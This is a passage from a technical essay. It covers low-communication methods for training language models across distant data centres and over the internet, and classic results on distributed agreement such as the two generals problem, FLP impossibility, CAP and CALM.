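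The analysis allows 5% of each training step, about 250 milliseconds, for exchanging gradients. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. To send the gradients in the remaining time, neighbouring sites need links of 6 petabits per second, about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

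Because these sites still exchange full gradients at every step, the model should turn out as it would if trained in one building. Distance adds little time to each step, even on a global scale. Light would take 200 milliseconds to travel around the Earth through fibre, about 4% of a step, though the operator would then need even more bandwidth to stay within the time limit.

The calculation assumes that engineers have already solved coordination inside each site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that three-month runs above 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations can't be efficient with present technology, because moving data within and between chips starts to take longer than the arithmetic. The 10-gigawatt run would use 5 × 10²⁸ operations, so it might be inefficient even at a single site, and the distance between sites would be a minor part of the problem.

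Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough electricity. Long links can fail, permits for fibre across several states take time, and some future training method may need more communication than today's. Epoch AI expects companies to spread out mainly above 10 gigawatts, when no single place can supply enough power.

### Exchanging less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, changed the training method so that it would work over poor connections. The name stands for "distributed low-communication". Training proceeds in rounds:

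1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains on its own text for H steps, for example 500, using an ordinary optimiser and without contacting the others.
3. Each site m subtracts its new weights θ_m from the old ones.
4. The M sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m).
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights: θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ).
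6. Every site replaces its weights with θ_new and starts the next round.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50. Virginia's training lowers it to 0.44, and Oregon's lowers it to 0.48. These drops of 0.06 and 0.02 average 0.04, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.46. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, the optimiser pushes it below 0.46. In the experiments, simple averaging gave clearly worse models.

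The evidence for this method is mainly experimental. As Charles and colleagues point out, Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so standard optimisation theory doesn't fully justify treating it as one. The method also needs frequent enough contact between sites, because models that have drifted far apart are much harder to average.

The 2023 experiments used a model of 150 million parameters and eight workers, each representing a separate site. The workers exchanged parameter differences every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same computation and text. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next tokens, so lower is better. A single worker that ran eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Douillard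 and colleagues also gave each worker a different type of text and expected the copies to diverge, but the final results were about as good as when all workers had the same mix.

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but it still sends all the weights at once. The link sits idle for most of a round and then has to carry everything while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

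- The sites exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, which lowers the peak load on the link.
- They keep training while those layers are in transit.
- They shorten each number in the exchanged differences to four bits.

Streaming DiLoCo was compared with data-parallel training on a model with a billion parameters, using two copies of the model and 250 billion tokens of text. Data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11, a 400-fold reduction. A factor of 100 comes from exchanging each layer only every 100 steps, and the remaining factor of four comes from using fewer bits for each number. Both methods ended with the same loss, a measure of the error in predicting the next token. Over a link of one gigabit per second, the data-parallel run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run less than nine.

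Keeping the chips busy while data travels also hides latency. In a test on a smaller model, the sites could apply each update up to ten steps late with less than a 0.2% increase in loss. If a step takes 20 seconds, that allows a delay of more than three minutes, far longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return.

### Does it work for larger models?

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with data-parallel training on models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with DiLoCo synchronizing every 30 steps. The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data-parallel training, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

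| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four copies, it was slightly larger at 10 billion than at 4 billion. The researchers predicted the training settings for those two sizes from smaller models instead of tuning them, so the increase may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume the penalty will vanish.

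The minus signs in the two-copy column reflect a gain from the outer optimiser. At 10 billion parameters, a single copy with the outer optimiser beat data-parallel training by 0.2%, the same margin as two copies, so a company that kept everything in one building could get the same gain.

The researchers also simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips working half the time on a model with 405 billion parameters. Data-parallel training needed 127 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 2 if it exchanged updates every 100 steps and 0.7 if it exchanged them every 300. Larger models can train over links of similar bandwidth because the computation in each step grows faster than the number of weights, leaving more time to send them.

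FlexDeMo also reduces traffic, by exchanging only part of the optimiser's information. In *DeToNATION*, From, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report that it reached a similar loss to training with full gradient exchange and ran substantially faster. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a framework that combines compression with local training for models of up to 100 billion parameters.

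### Letting the copies differ

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to finish its round before any can continue, so one broken machine can delay every site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes that requirement. Separate groups of chips, which the team calls learners, each train a copy of the model. A central program collects one small piece at a time from whichever learners are ready, waits briefly for slower ones, combines the pieces and sends out the result. If a learner breaks down, the others continue. When the broken learner returns, it starts from its old weights and catches up as new pieces arrive.

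The team tested this with simulated breakdowns. If each chip fails about once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a data-parallel system that could drop broken groups of chips and continue. A model with 5 billion parameters scored 69.8 on text tests with the decoupled system and 69.7 with data-parallel training. Without simulated failures, the decoupled system also matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters.

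The drawback is that the copies are no longer identical. The researchers describe this as a deliberate tradeoff, giving up identical weights everywhere at every moment for training that survives broken machines and slow links. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) goes further. In the simplest method it considers, each site applies the average differences one full round late, and the sites never make their weights equal. Occasionally averaging the copies to make them match again gave no benefit. During such a run, the "one model" is a group of similar models that keep adjusting to each other's updates, and it becomes a single file only when someone saves a final version.

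### Training runs outside the laboratory

Many of the bandwidth and failure figures above come from simulations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such training, divides real long-distance runs into two groups by who owns the hardware. Large companies connect their own data centres, while looser communities pool machines over the internet. The table includes both groups.

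| Developer and run | Parameters | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States |
| NVIDIA, a test | 340 billion | Two data centres 1,000 km apart |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Over the internet |
| Pluralis Research, Protocol Model | 8 billion | Over the internet, with the layers split up |
| Nous Research, Consilience | 40 billion | Over the internet |
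| Covenant AI, Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Over the internet |

Google's run is the best evidence that the newer methods work over real distances, because it used actual wide-area connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the regions were connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. However, Google had a reason to publicise the result, and the model, at 12 billion parameters, is small for a company of its size.

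Large laboratories have also spread training across sites in more conventional ways. According to Epoch AI, Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data centre buildings using data parallelism. Microsoft is planning a network of large AI data centres in different regions, partly so that the centres can train models together.

INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet in 2024 on a trillion tokens, using DiLoCo with eight-bit numbers and an exchange every 100 steps. Epoch AI reports that the machines worked independently for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so communication took about 16% of the time. The model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has far fewer parameters but was trained around the same time with a similar amount of computation. This suggests that distributing the training did little to reduce the model's capability.

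Pluralis needs a different technique because its volunteers' machines may be too small to hold a whole model. It splits the model's layers into a pipeline across the machines and compresses the activations by up to 100 times. This works better for training than for generating text, because in training the activations for thousands of tokens can be sent together. Covenant AI's run is the largest of the internet efforts in the table. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on low-traffic training, cites a 2026 report whose title describes the run's participants as "trustless peers". Because participants may be strangers, such a network also has to guard against bad contributions, a problem that a company with its own data centres can mostly ignore.

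### How far can training over the internet grow?

Epoch AI calculates that simple data-parallel training of a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years over ordinary home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second. The bandwidth-saving methods remove most of that obstacle, and Epoch AI concludes that training frontier-sized models over the internet is probably technically feasible. Gathering enough chips is harder than overcoming the bandwidth limit.

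At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant AI's network, the biggest active one that Epoch AI found, was about 300 times smaller than the largest AI data centres. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold each year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing five-fold. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in five to six years.

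Epoch AI doubts that networks training models over the internet will keep growing as fast as they have. Much of their early growth came from starting with almost nothing, and later growth has to come from hardware whose owners have other uses for it. Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how much hardware might be available. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity. Together, these cases suggest that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

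A hundredfold range leaves much uncertain, and the two cases rewarded participants differently. Bitcoin pays its miners directly, and nobody has yet shown that a jointly trained model can pay its contributors as reliably. Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training won't reach the frontier this decade seems reasonable, but it rests mainly on economics and only slightly on physical limits on communication. Whether pooled hardware could still create new centres of power is a separate question.

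### Why reinforcement learning travels well

After learning from existing text, a model usually goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the machines spend their time producing attempts, which they can do without exchanging data with each other.

The machines that produce attempts also send back very little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, while the gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 50 million times larger. Most of the traffic goes the other way, when the machines that update the model send them new weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, the weights total 64 gigabytes and take about nine minutes to send over a link of one gigabit per second.

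The machines can keep working during those nine minutes. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they use old weights, often two to five updates behind the latest version, according to Epoch AI. Their attempts are slightly out of date but still useful. The training machines must repeat some work, though, because they have to run each attempt through the current weights before they can learn from it.

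Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. More than 800 machines in different places produced attempts at problems. The system compared several attempts at each problem and discarded the whole group if none was better than the rest, because the model can't learn from such a group. Each update therefore required more attempts, and the scattered machines ended up doing four times as much computation as the closely connected machines that updated the weights.

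This makes distance less important as laboratories put more of their computation into reinforcement learning. Distance would matter even less for agents that learn from tasks lasting hours, because a delay of a few minutes would be short compared with each attempt. Even so, Prime Intellect, which specialises in distributed training, trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, on hardware in one place.

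### The cost of adding more sites

With DiLoCo, adding sites does more harm than moving them farther apart. In the 2023 experiments by Douillard and colleagues, going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times as much computation but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. Epoch AI estimates from a later comparison by Charles and colleagues that going from one copy to eight wastes about a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase wasted the same share, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one. This extrapolates far beyond eight copies, but even a much smaller penalty would matter when a training run costs billions of dollars.

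Part of the reason is that the changes from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found. Averaging them cancels much of the movement, and with 16 learners the average is only about a quarter as long as each separate change. The paper's method partly corrects this by averaging the lengths and the directions separately. Even with the correction, a 2-billion-parameter model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 with 8 learners to 33.6 with 16, though its text score did not change. The paper suggests that larger models trained on more text would be less affected.

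Compression has a limit too. In the same experiments, cutting each exchanged number from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the loss by 32% and ruined the model.

DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each site has to store the last shared weights and the outer optimiser's record as well as its own copy. Douillard and colleagues put the extra at 66% if nothing is done to reduce it, although Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of it in cheaper memory. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Each machine trains and sends updates for only the experts assigned to it, so the sites don't each have to train the full model.

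Distributed and ordinary models may also differ slightly in particular skills. After further training, an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model scored 21.4 on a test of knowledge, while one trained with the decoupled system scored 18.6. On mathematics, the distributed model scored 35.4 and the ordinary one 23.8. Gaps that large in opposite directions look more like chance than a general loss of ability, but a second distributed model, trained through simulated failures, also scored lower on knowledge. The test would need to be repeated on larger models to know whether the differences are due to chance.

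None of these limits comes from the speed of light. Suppose a data centre on the Moon helped to train a trillion-parameter model, with each training step taking 20 seconds. If the sites exchanged one four-bit number per parameter, each exchange would contain four trillion bits and take nearly two hours at 600 megabits per second, a rate within reach of existing laser links. The sites could exchange data every 500 steps, or about every 2.8 hours, and the 1.3-second delay would hardly matter.

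For Mars, each exchange would take more than nine days over a radio link of 5 megabits per second. Each site would run about 40,000 training steps on its own in that time, 20 times the longest gap in the 2023 experiments. Light takes at most 22 minutes to reach Mars, or 66 training steps. A link of 400 megabits per second would allow an exchange every 500 steps, and a method that applies updates one round late could let training continue during the remaining delay. Two planets could then train one model together, although a model split between them would respond too slowly for conversation.

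## What can distant agents agree on, and how long must they wait?

Two sites that train a model can let their copies differ for a while and average them later, but agents that act in the world often have to agree on one answer. If sites in Frankfurt and Singapore promise the same 500 pumps to different customers, they can't average the promises. They have to exchange messages to settle which customer gets the pumps.

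Banks and databases have the same problem, and since the 1970s computer scientists have proved several results about what separate machines can and can't agree on. The proofs depend only on what information has reached each machine and on assumptions about links and clocks, so they apply to a superintelligent agent as much as to a cash machine. Engineers work around these limits by finding an assumption they can relax.

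### The two generals problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too.

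General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

No protocol (a fixed set of rules for what each party sends and does) solves the problem. If one did, the sender of the last message to arrive before an attack would attack without knowing whether the message had arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver would then have to attack without the message, which makes it unnecessary. The same argument removes every earlier message in turn, until B has to attack without ever having heard of the plan.

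This holds only if the generals demand certainty. Halpern and Moses note that if the generals know how likely messages are to fail, they can attack together with high probability. If the enemy catches each messenger one time in ten, and A sends ten messengers independently, all ten fail only once in ten billion attempts. A can then attack at dawn regardless, and B can attack if any messenger arrives. Failures on real links are often correlated, because a cut cable stops every copy of a message at once. Certainty remains impossible even if the generals don't have to attack at the same time. Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will.

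### Common knowledge and exact timing

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' difficulty in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means that everyone knows the fact φ, then common knowledge of φ is

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on.

A machine "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every situation compatible with the machine's observations so far.

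The higher levels can make a practical difference. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father keeps asking whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both keep answering no. Now suppose he first announces that at least one of them is muddy. Both knew that already, but Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because if her own forehead were clean, Bob would see no mud. After the announcement, Bob's first "no" proves to Alice that he can see mud on her. Bob reasons the same way, and both answer yes the second time. If the father had instead told each child privately, both would have kept answering no.

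Two levels of knowledge are enough for two muddy children, but the generals need every level, and each delivered message adds at most one. Suppose a protocol never lets one general attack without the other. A's decision depends only on what A has seen, so when A attacks, A would also attack in every other situation compatible with what A has seen. B attacks in all of those situations too, so A knows that both are attacking, and B knows it by the same reasoning. Because this holds every time they attack, both also know that both know it, and so on at every level. Exactly simultaneous action therefore requires common knowledge.

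Messages sent over an unreliable link can't create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that anything that is common knowledge at a given moment would have been common knowledge even if no message had arrived. The same is true if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay.

Even a reliable link can't give two agents common knowledge if its delay is slightly uncertain. Suppose an agent in Frankfurt sends a message to one in Singapore, and the message takes either 100 or 101 milliseconds and has no timestamp. Frankfurt knows that Singapore has the message 101 milliseconds after sending it. If the message took only 100, that moment comes a millisecond after it arrived. Singapore can't rule this out, so it has to wait an extra millisecond before it knows that Frankfurt knows. Frankfurt has to allow for that wait in turn, and each further level of "Frankfurt knows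 that Singapore knows" adds another millisecond. A thousand levels take about 1.1 seconds, and common knowledge is never reached because it needs infinitely many.

The obstacle to common knowledge is uncertainty about the delay, not its length. If every message took exactly 101 milliseconds, and this was common knowledge, the fact that a message had been sent would become common knowledge that long after it was sent. In principle, agents could gain common knowledge over a perfectly predictable link to Mars but not over a slightly irregular link between two machines on one desk.

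Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no new fact becomes common knowledge in a practical system, because every such system has some irregularity. The same is true of people, since no two children take in their father's words at exactly the same instant. People and databases still coordinate all the time because, as Halpern and Moses point out, most tasks don't require exact simultaneity. If a broadcast reaches every site within some short window, the sites can gain a weaker kind of common knowledge, in which "everyone knows" becomes "everyone knows within the window". This is enough for actions that have to happen within that window of each other. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) revises the definition so that arguments based on common knowledge still work in changing situations where the traditional kind never arises.

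Synchronised clocks can let distant agents act within a much shorter time of each other than a message takes to travel between them. If agents in Frankfurt and Singapore keep their clocks within a millisecond of each other and agree to change their prices at noon UTC, the changes will happen within a millisecond of each other, even though a message between the cities takes 100 milliseconds. The delay determines only how early they must make the plan. Agents on Mars could take part too, if the plan left Earth at least 22 minutes before noon, or 44 if the agents on Earth wanted an acknowledgement. Whichever side sent the last message could not be certain that it had arrived, so the safest schedules are those that agents fix before they separate.

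Databases also use clocks to agree on the order of events. A machine can stamp each change with the time, then wait as long as the largest possible clock error before letting anyone see the change. Google's Spanner works roughly this way. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives Spanner as an example of a consistent database spread over data centres worldwide.

### Reaching consensus when a machine may crash

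Consensus means that separate machines settle on one value by exchanging messages, even if some fail. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that under certain conditions no protocol can guarantee consensus.

Fischer and colleagues assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but with no limit on how long delivery takes. Machines may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks. At most one machine may stop without warning, and the others can't tell whether it has stopped or is just slow. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1 and follows fixed rules without randomness. Any machines that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible results, which rules out a protocol that always chooses 0. Fischer and colleagues required only that some machine eventually decide, and proved that every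 protocol can run forever without any machine deciding.

A state of the whole system is "open" if it can still lead to either value, and "closed" if it can lead to only one. The proof has two steps.

1. **Some starting state is open.** Suppose every starting state were closed. Arrange them in a chain in which each differs from the next in only one machine's value. Somewhere in the chain, a start that leads to 0 is next to one that leads to 1. Now suppose the machine in which they differ stops immediately. The other machines see exactly the same things in both cases, so they must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
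2. **The network can always keep an open state open.** Take any message waiting for a machine P, and suppose that delivering it always closed the outcome, however long the network held it back. Then at some point the result would depend on one other event: delivering the message before that event would lead to 0, and delivering it afterwards would lead to 1. If the event happens on a different machine, the order can't matter, because neither machine has seen what happened on the other. If it also happens on P, suppose P falls silent. The others must decide without P, because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and when it wakes up, either order is still possible, so whatever the others decided could be wrong.

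A network can deliver every message and still prevent a decision forever by repeating the second step. This requires extremely unlucky timing, so the theorem doesn't mean that consensus usually fails. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if a majority of machines are running at the start and none stops later, so the problem comes from machines that crash partway through. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer extended the result in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, showing that limiting message delay isn't enough by itself, and neither is limiting how much faster one machine can run than another.

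Machines can get around the theorem by using randomness, if they are required only to decide with probability 1. In a typical protocol, when votes are split, each machine tosses a coin to choose its next vote, and the machines can decide once the coins agree. With five machines, the coins all match one time in 16, so the chance of still being undecided after 100 rounds is about 1 in 600, and it keeps falling with more rounds. Unlucky timing can't prevent a decision forever, because message delays can't depend on coins that haven't been tossed yet.

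Engineers more often use timeouts. If a machine hasn't replied within a set time, the others carry on as if it had crashed. They may be wrong, and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed how to make such mistakes harmless in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. In their models, either a limit on delay exists but is unknown, or a known limit starts to hold at some unknown time. Their protocols never let two working machines decide differently, however badly the network performs, and they reach a decision once it performs well for long enough. According to DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), this work gave practitioners the right tool for building systems that survive faults.

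To survive t crashes in these models, a system needs at least 2t + 1 machines, so five machines can survive two crashes. Four could not, because if the network split them into two pairs, each pair might conclude that the other had crashed and decide by itself. If faulty machines may send false messages instead of just stopping, which is a concern when the machines belong to rivals, the system needs at least 3t + 1, or seven machines to tolerate two faulty ones.

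### A majority vote among five sites

Suppose the supply company runs five sites, in Frankfurt, Dublin, Virginia, Oregon and Singapore. One site acts as leader and proposes a decision, such as which customer gets the pumps. The others record it and reply. The decision is final once three sites, including the leader, have recorded it. Any two groups of three sites share at least one site, so a later leader that consults a majority will learn of the decision. Raft, a consensus protocol that Lin and colleagues describe, uses majorities in this way to add entries to a shared log.

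The table uses plausible round-trip times over fibre, in milliseconds, and ignores computing time. The leader already has its own vote, so it waits for only the two fastest replies.

| Leader | Two fastest replies | Wait for a majority | Wait for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Dublin 25, Virginia 90 | 90 | 200 |
| Dublin | Frankfurt 25, Virginia 80 | 80 | 220 |
| Virginia | Oregon 40, Dublin 80 | 80 | 210 |
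| Oregon | Virginia 40, Dublin 120 | 120 | 170 |
| Singapore | Oregon 170, Frankfurt 200 | 200 | 220 |

A majority vote is faster than a unanimous one because the leader doesn't have to wait for the two slowest sites. If the two nearest sites crash, the leader has to wait for the farthest one, which takes as long as waiting for all five. Agents elsewhere also have to wait for their request to reach the leader and the answer to return. With the leader in Frankfurt, an agent in Singapore waits 200 milliseconds for that round trip and 90 for the vote, or 290 in total.

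If Frankfurt itself crashes, the other sites first have to detect the failure. Suppose they wait one second before Dublin takes over. Dublin then needs one round of messages to gain a majority's support and another to settle the decision. Each round now takes 120 milliseconds, because Frankfurt can't reply, so the whole process takes about 1.24 seconds. That delay hardly matters for shipping plans, but it would be a long interruption for agents that respond to each other in milliseconds.

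If two of the five sites were on Mars, the three on Earth could still form a majority without them in a fraction of a second. A request from Mars would take between 6 and 44 minutes to get an answer. If a third site moved to Mars, and the leader was there too, Mars would get the quick answers and Earth would have to wait. A majority vote can work across any distance, but those far from the majority do most of the waiting.

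### The choice between consistency and availability

A majority vote also stops working for any site that can't contact a majority of the sites. Suppose the only link to Singapore breaks, and a customer there asks for the pumps. Singapore can't find out whether Frankfurt has promised them to someone else, so it must either refuse to answer until the link is back or promise the pumps and risk that Frankfurt has done the same.

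This is the CAP theorem, named after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. A partition is a break that divides the network. Eric Brewer proposed the theorem, and *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) states it informally as the rule that a system can have only two of the three properties. Since operators can't prevent every break, they have to decide what each site should do during one. They can choose differently for different tasks, for example by letting Singapore quote prices but not promise pumps.

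Even an ordinary delay has the same effect as a short break in the connection if an answer is due before a message can arrive. If a site in Singapore has to answer a customer within 50 milliseconds and a message from Frankfurt takes 100, the site has to answer without that message, just as it would if the connection were down.

A related result sets a minimum cost for keeping shared records. Suppose every site must see reads and writes as if they had happened in a single order, which keeps each site's own actions in sequence but needn't match the clock. Let r be the time a read takes, w the time a write takes, and d the shortest time a message takes between two sites. Then

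r + w ≥ d.

To prove this, suppose each site raises a flag in the shared record before it sells the pumps, then checks the other site's flag, and sells only if that flag is down. Both sites start at the same moment. If a write and a read together take less than d, both sites finish before any message arrives, so each finds the other's flag down and sells. But in any single order of events, one flag goes up first, and the site that raises its flag second must see the first flag up when it checks. So a system that fast can't give both sites a single order of events.

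With a one-way delay of 100 milliseconds, the company can have instant reads and 100-millisecond writes, or the reverse, or 50 milliseconds for each. No design can make both fast, however much bandwidth the company buys. Fast reads suit sites that read far more often than they write.

### Different best prices in New York and Chicago

Automated trading firms work under these limits. Many American shares trade on machines in New Jersey, while share-index futures trade on machines outside Chicago, about 1,200 kilometres away. Light takes 4 milliseconds to cover that distance, and a signal in fibre takes at least 6. A trading program may react in microseconds. If it takes 10 microseconds to decide, a round trip at the speed of light takes 8 milliseconds, or 800 times as long, which gives a delay ratio of 800.

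Suppose exchanges in Chicago and New York trade the same fund. The cheapest offer is $100.00 in Chicago and $100.02 in New York. At noon, somebody buys every share offered at $100.00 in Chicago, and the next offer there is $100.05. A millisecond later, somebody buys every share offered at $100.02 in New York, and the next offer there is $100.04. For about the next three milliseconds, firms in New York still see a best price of $100.00 in Chicago, and firms in Chicago still see a best price of $100.02 in New York. Both offers are gone and the true best price is $100.04, but nobody in either city can know that yet.

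If a firm in New York sends an order for the $100.00 offer, the order will reach Chicago too late. Faster computers wouldn't help. Firms have built chains of microwave towers between the two areas because radio travels faster through air than light does through glass, but this saves only about 2 milliseconds each way.

The exchanges avoid disputes by giving one place authority over each list of offers. The machines in Chicago and New York each set the order of trades in their own city without waiting for the other. A firm can divide its own authority in a similar way. If it wants to buy at most 10,000 shares, it can put a program in each city and let each buy up to 5,000, so their combined purchases can't exceed the limit. The programs can exchange news and adjust their limits later.

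Prices in the two cities still stay close, because any gap gives traders a reason to buy in the cheaper city and sell in the other. This happens without a shared, up-to-date record, and with most participants pursuing their own profit. It is some evidence that a high delay ratio need not split a market into separate ones. It is weaker evidence about agents that must act as a single unit, because traders need only respond to the same prices, and they lose money when news reaches them late.

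### What needs no waiting

Some tasks need no agreement about order. Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two jobs that databases spread over several machines have to do. One is to detect deadlock, which happens when programs wait for each other in a circle. Each machine has a record of some of the waits and sends it to the others. A machine can report a deadlock as soon as its records show a complete circle, because later information can't undo the circle.

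The other job is to find "garbage", pieces of data that no program can reach any more. A machine that finds no path to a piece of data can't safely delete it until it has checked with every other machine, because any of them may have one.

Deadlock detection is monotonic, which means that new information can add conclusions but never withdraw any. In symbols, a program P is monotonic if

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T),

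where S and T are sets of inputs. The CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. In the supply network, any site can announce that a batch of pumps has a defect as soon as it sees one report. It can't announce that no site has found a defect without asking every site.

The "if" half of the proof is fairly simple. If conclusions only accumulate, the order in which messages arrive doesn't matter, and every machine ends up with the same conclusions. For the "only if" half, the theorists Ameloot and colleagues had to distinguish coordination from merely moving data. They counted a program as coordinating if it has to send messages however the data is spread over the machines, even when one machine holds all of it. For example, even if Frankfurt held every defect report in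 the company, it would have to ask the other sites to know that it did.

Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, prove the theorem in a simple general model of distributed computation. However, *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that the theorem's "only if" half fails in networks where machines work in synchronised rounds and broadcast to everyone. A machine in such a network can learn something from not receiving a message, because a message that hasn't arrived by the end of the round isn't coming.

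Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, use a similar idea to merge data automatically. An online shopping cart can store every item the customer has added as a set, and two servers that have received different clicks can combine their sets. Deleted items usually go in a second set, so that both sets only grow, and the customer sees the items in the first set that are not in the second. An item that arrives after payment would be lost. To prevent this, the customer's browser can send a list of all its earlier clicks with the payment, so that the server can wait for any it has not received.

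For the pumps, each site could keep a running total of its own sales and add it to the latest totals it has received from elsewhere. The sites would eventually agree on how many pumps the company had sold. But merging totals can't enforce a limit of 500, because both sites may sell the last pump before either learns of the other's sale. The company can split the stock between the sites in advance, or accept occasional overselling and correct it afterwards. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of a shop that sends an apology and a coupon when an item turns out to be out of stock.

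Avoiding coordination can save a great deal of time even inside one building. Some leading data stores reportedly spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and a store designed without it reportedly ran more than a hundred times faster. It is an open question whether the theorem could extend to results that only need to be approximately the same, such as when machines train a model by updating shared weights without waiting for each other.

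Few real systems are monotonic throughout, so designers often need to work out which decisions require coordination. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, illustrates this with an election with three voters. Once two ballots for the same candidate have arrived, anyone can announce the winner without waiting for the third. If the first two ballots are for different candidates, it is safe to report that nobody has a majority yet, but announcing that as the final result requires somebody to close the polls and rule out the missing ballot. Hellerstein calls such an irrevocable choice a commitment, and shows how to put all the necessary commitments in one part of a system so that later parts need none. In the supply network, the five sites could vote on an ordered list of decisions, and every warehouse could then follow the list at its own pace.

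### Agreeing on beliefs

Agents may also need to agree about facts, such as how likely a canal is to close. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same estimate of an event's probability if they start with the same prior (the same probabilities before seeing any evidence), update it correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates.

Suppose Alice's estimate is p and Bob's is q, and consider all the situations that their common knowledge leaves possible. Alice's private evidence divides these situations into groups, and her estimate must be p in every group, or p wouldn't be common knowledge. Her average estimate over all the situations is therefore p. By the same argument, Bob's is q. Because they started with the same probabilities, the two averages must be equal, so p equals q.

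Aumann's theorem doesn't cover how long the conversation takes. In the standard version, Alice announces her estimate, Bob revises his and announces it, Alice revises hers, and so on. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, shows that for two agents to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange on the order of

1/(δε²)

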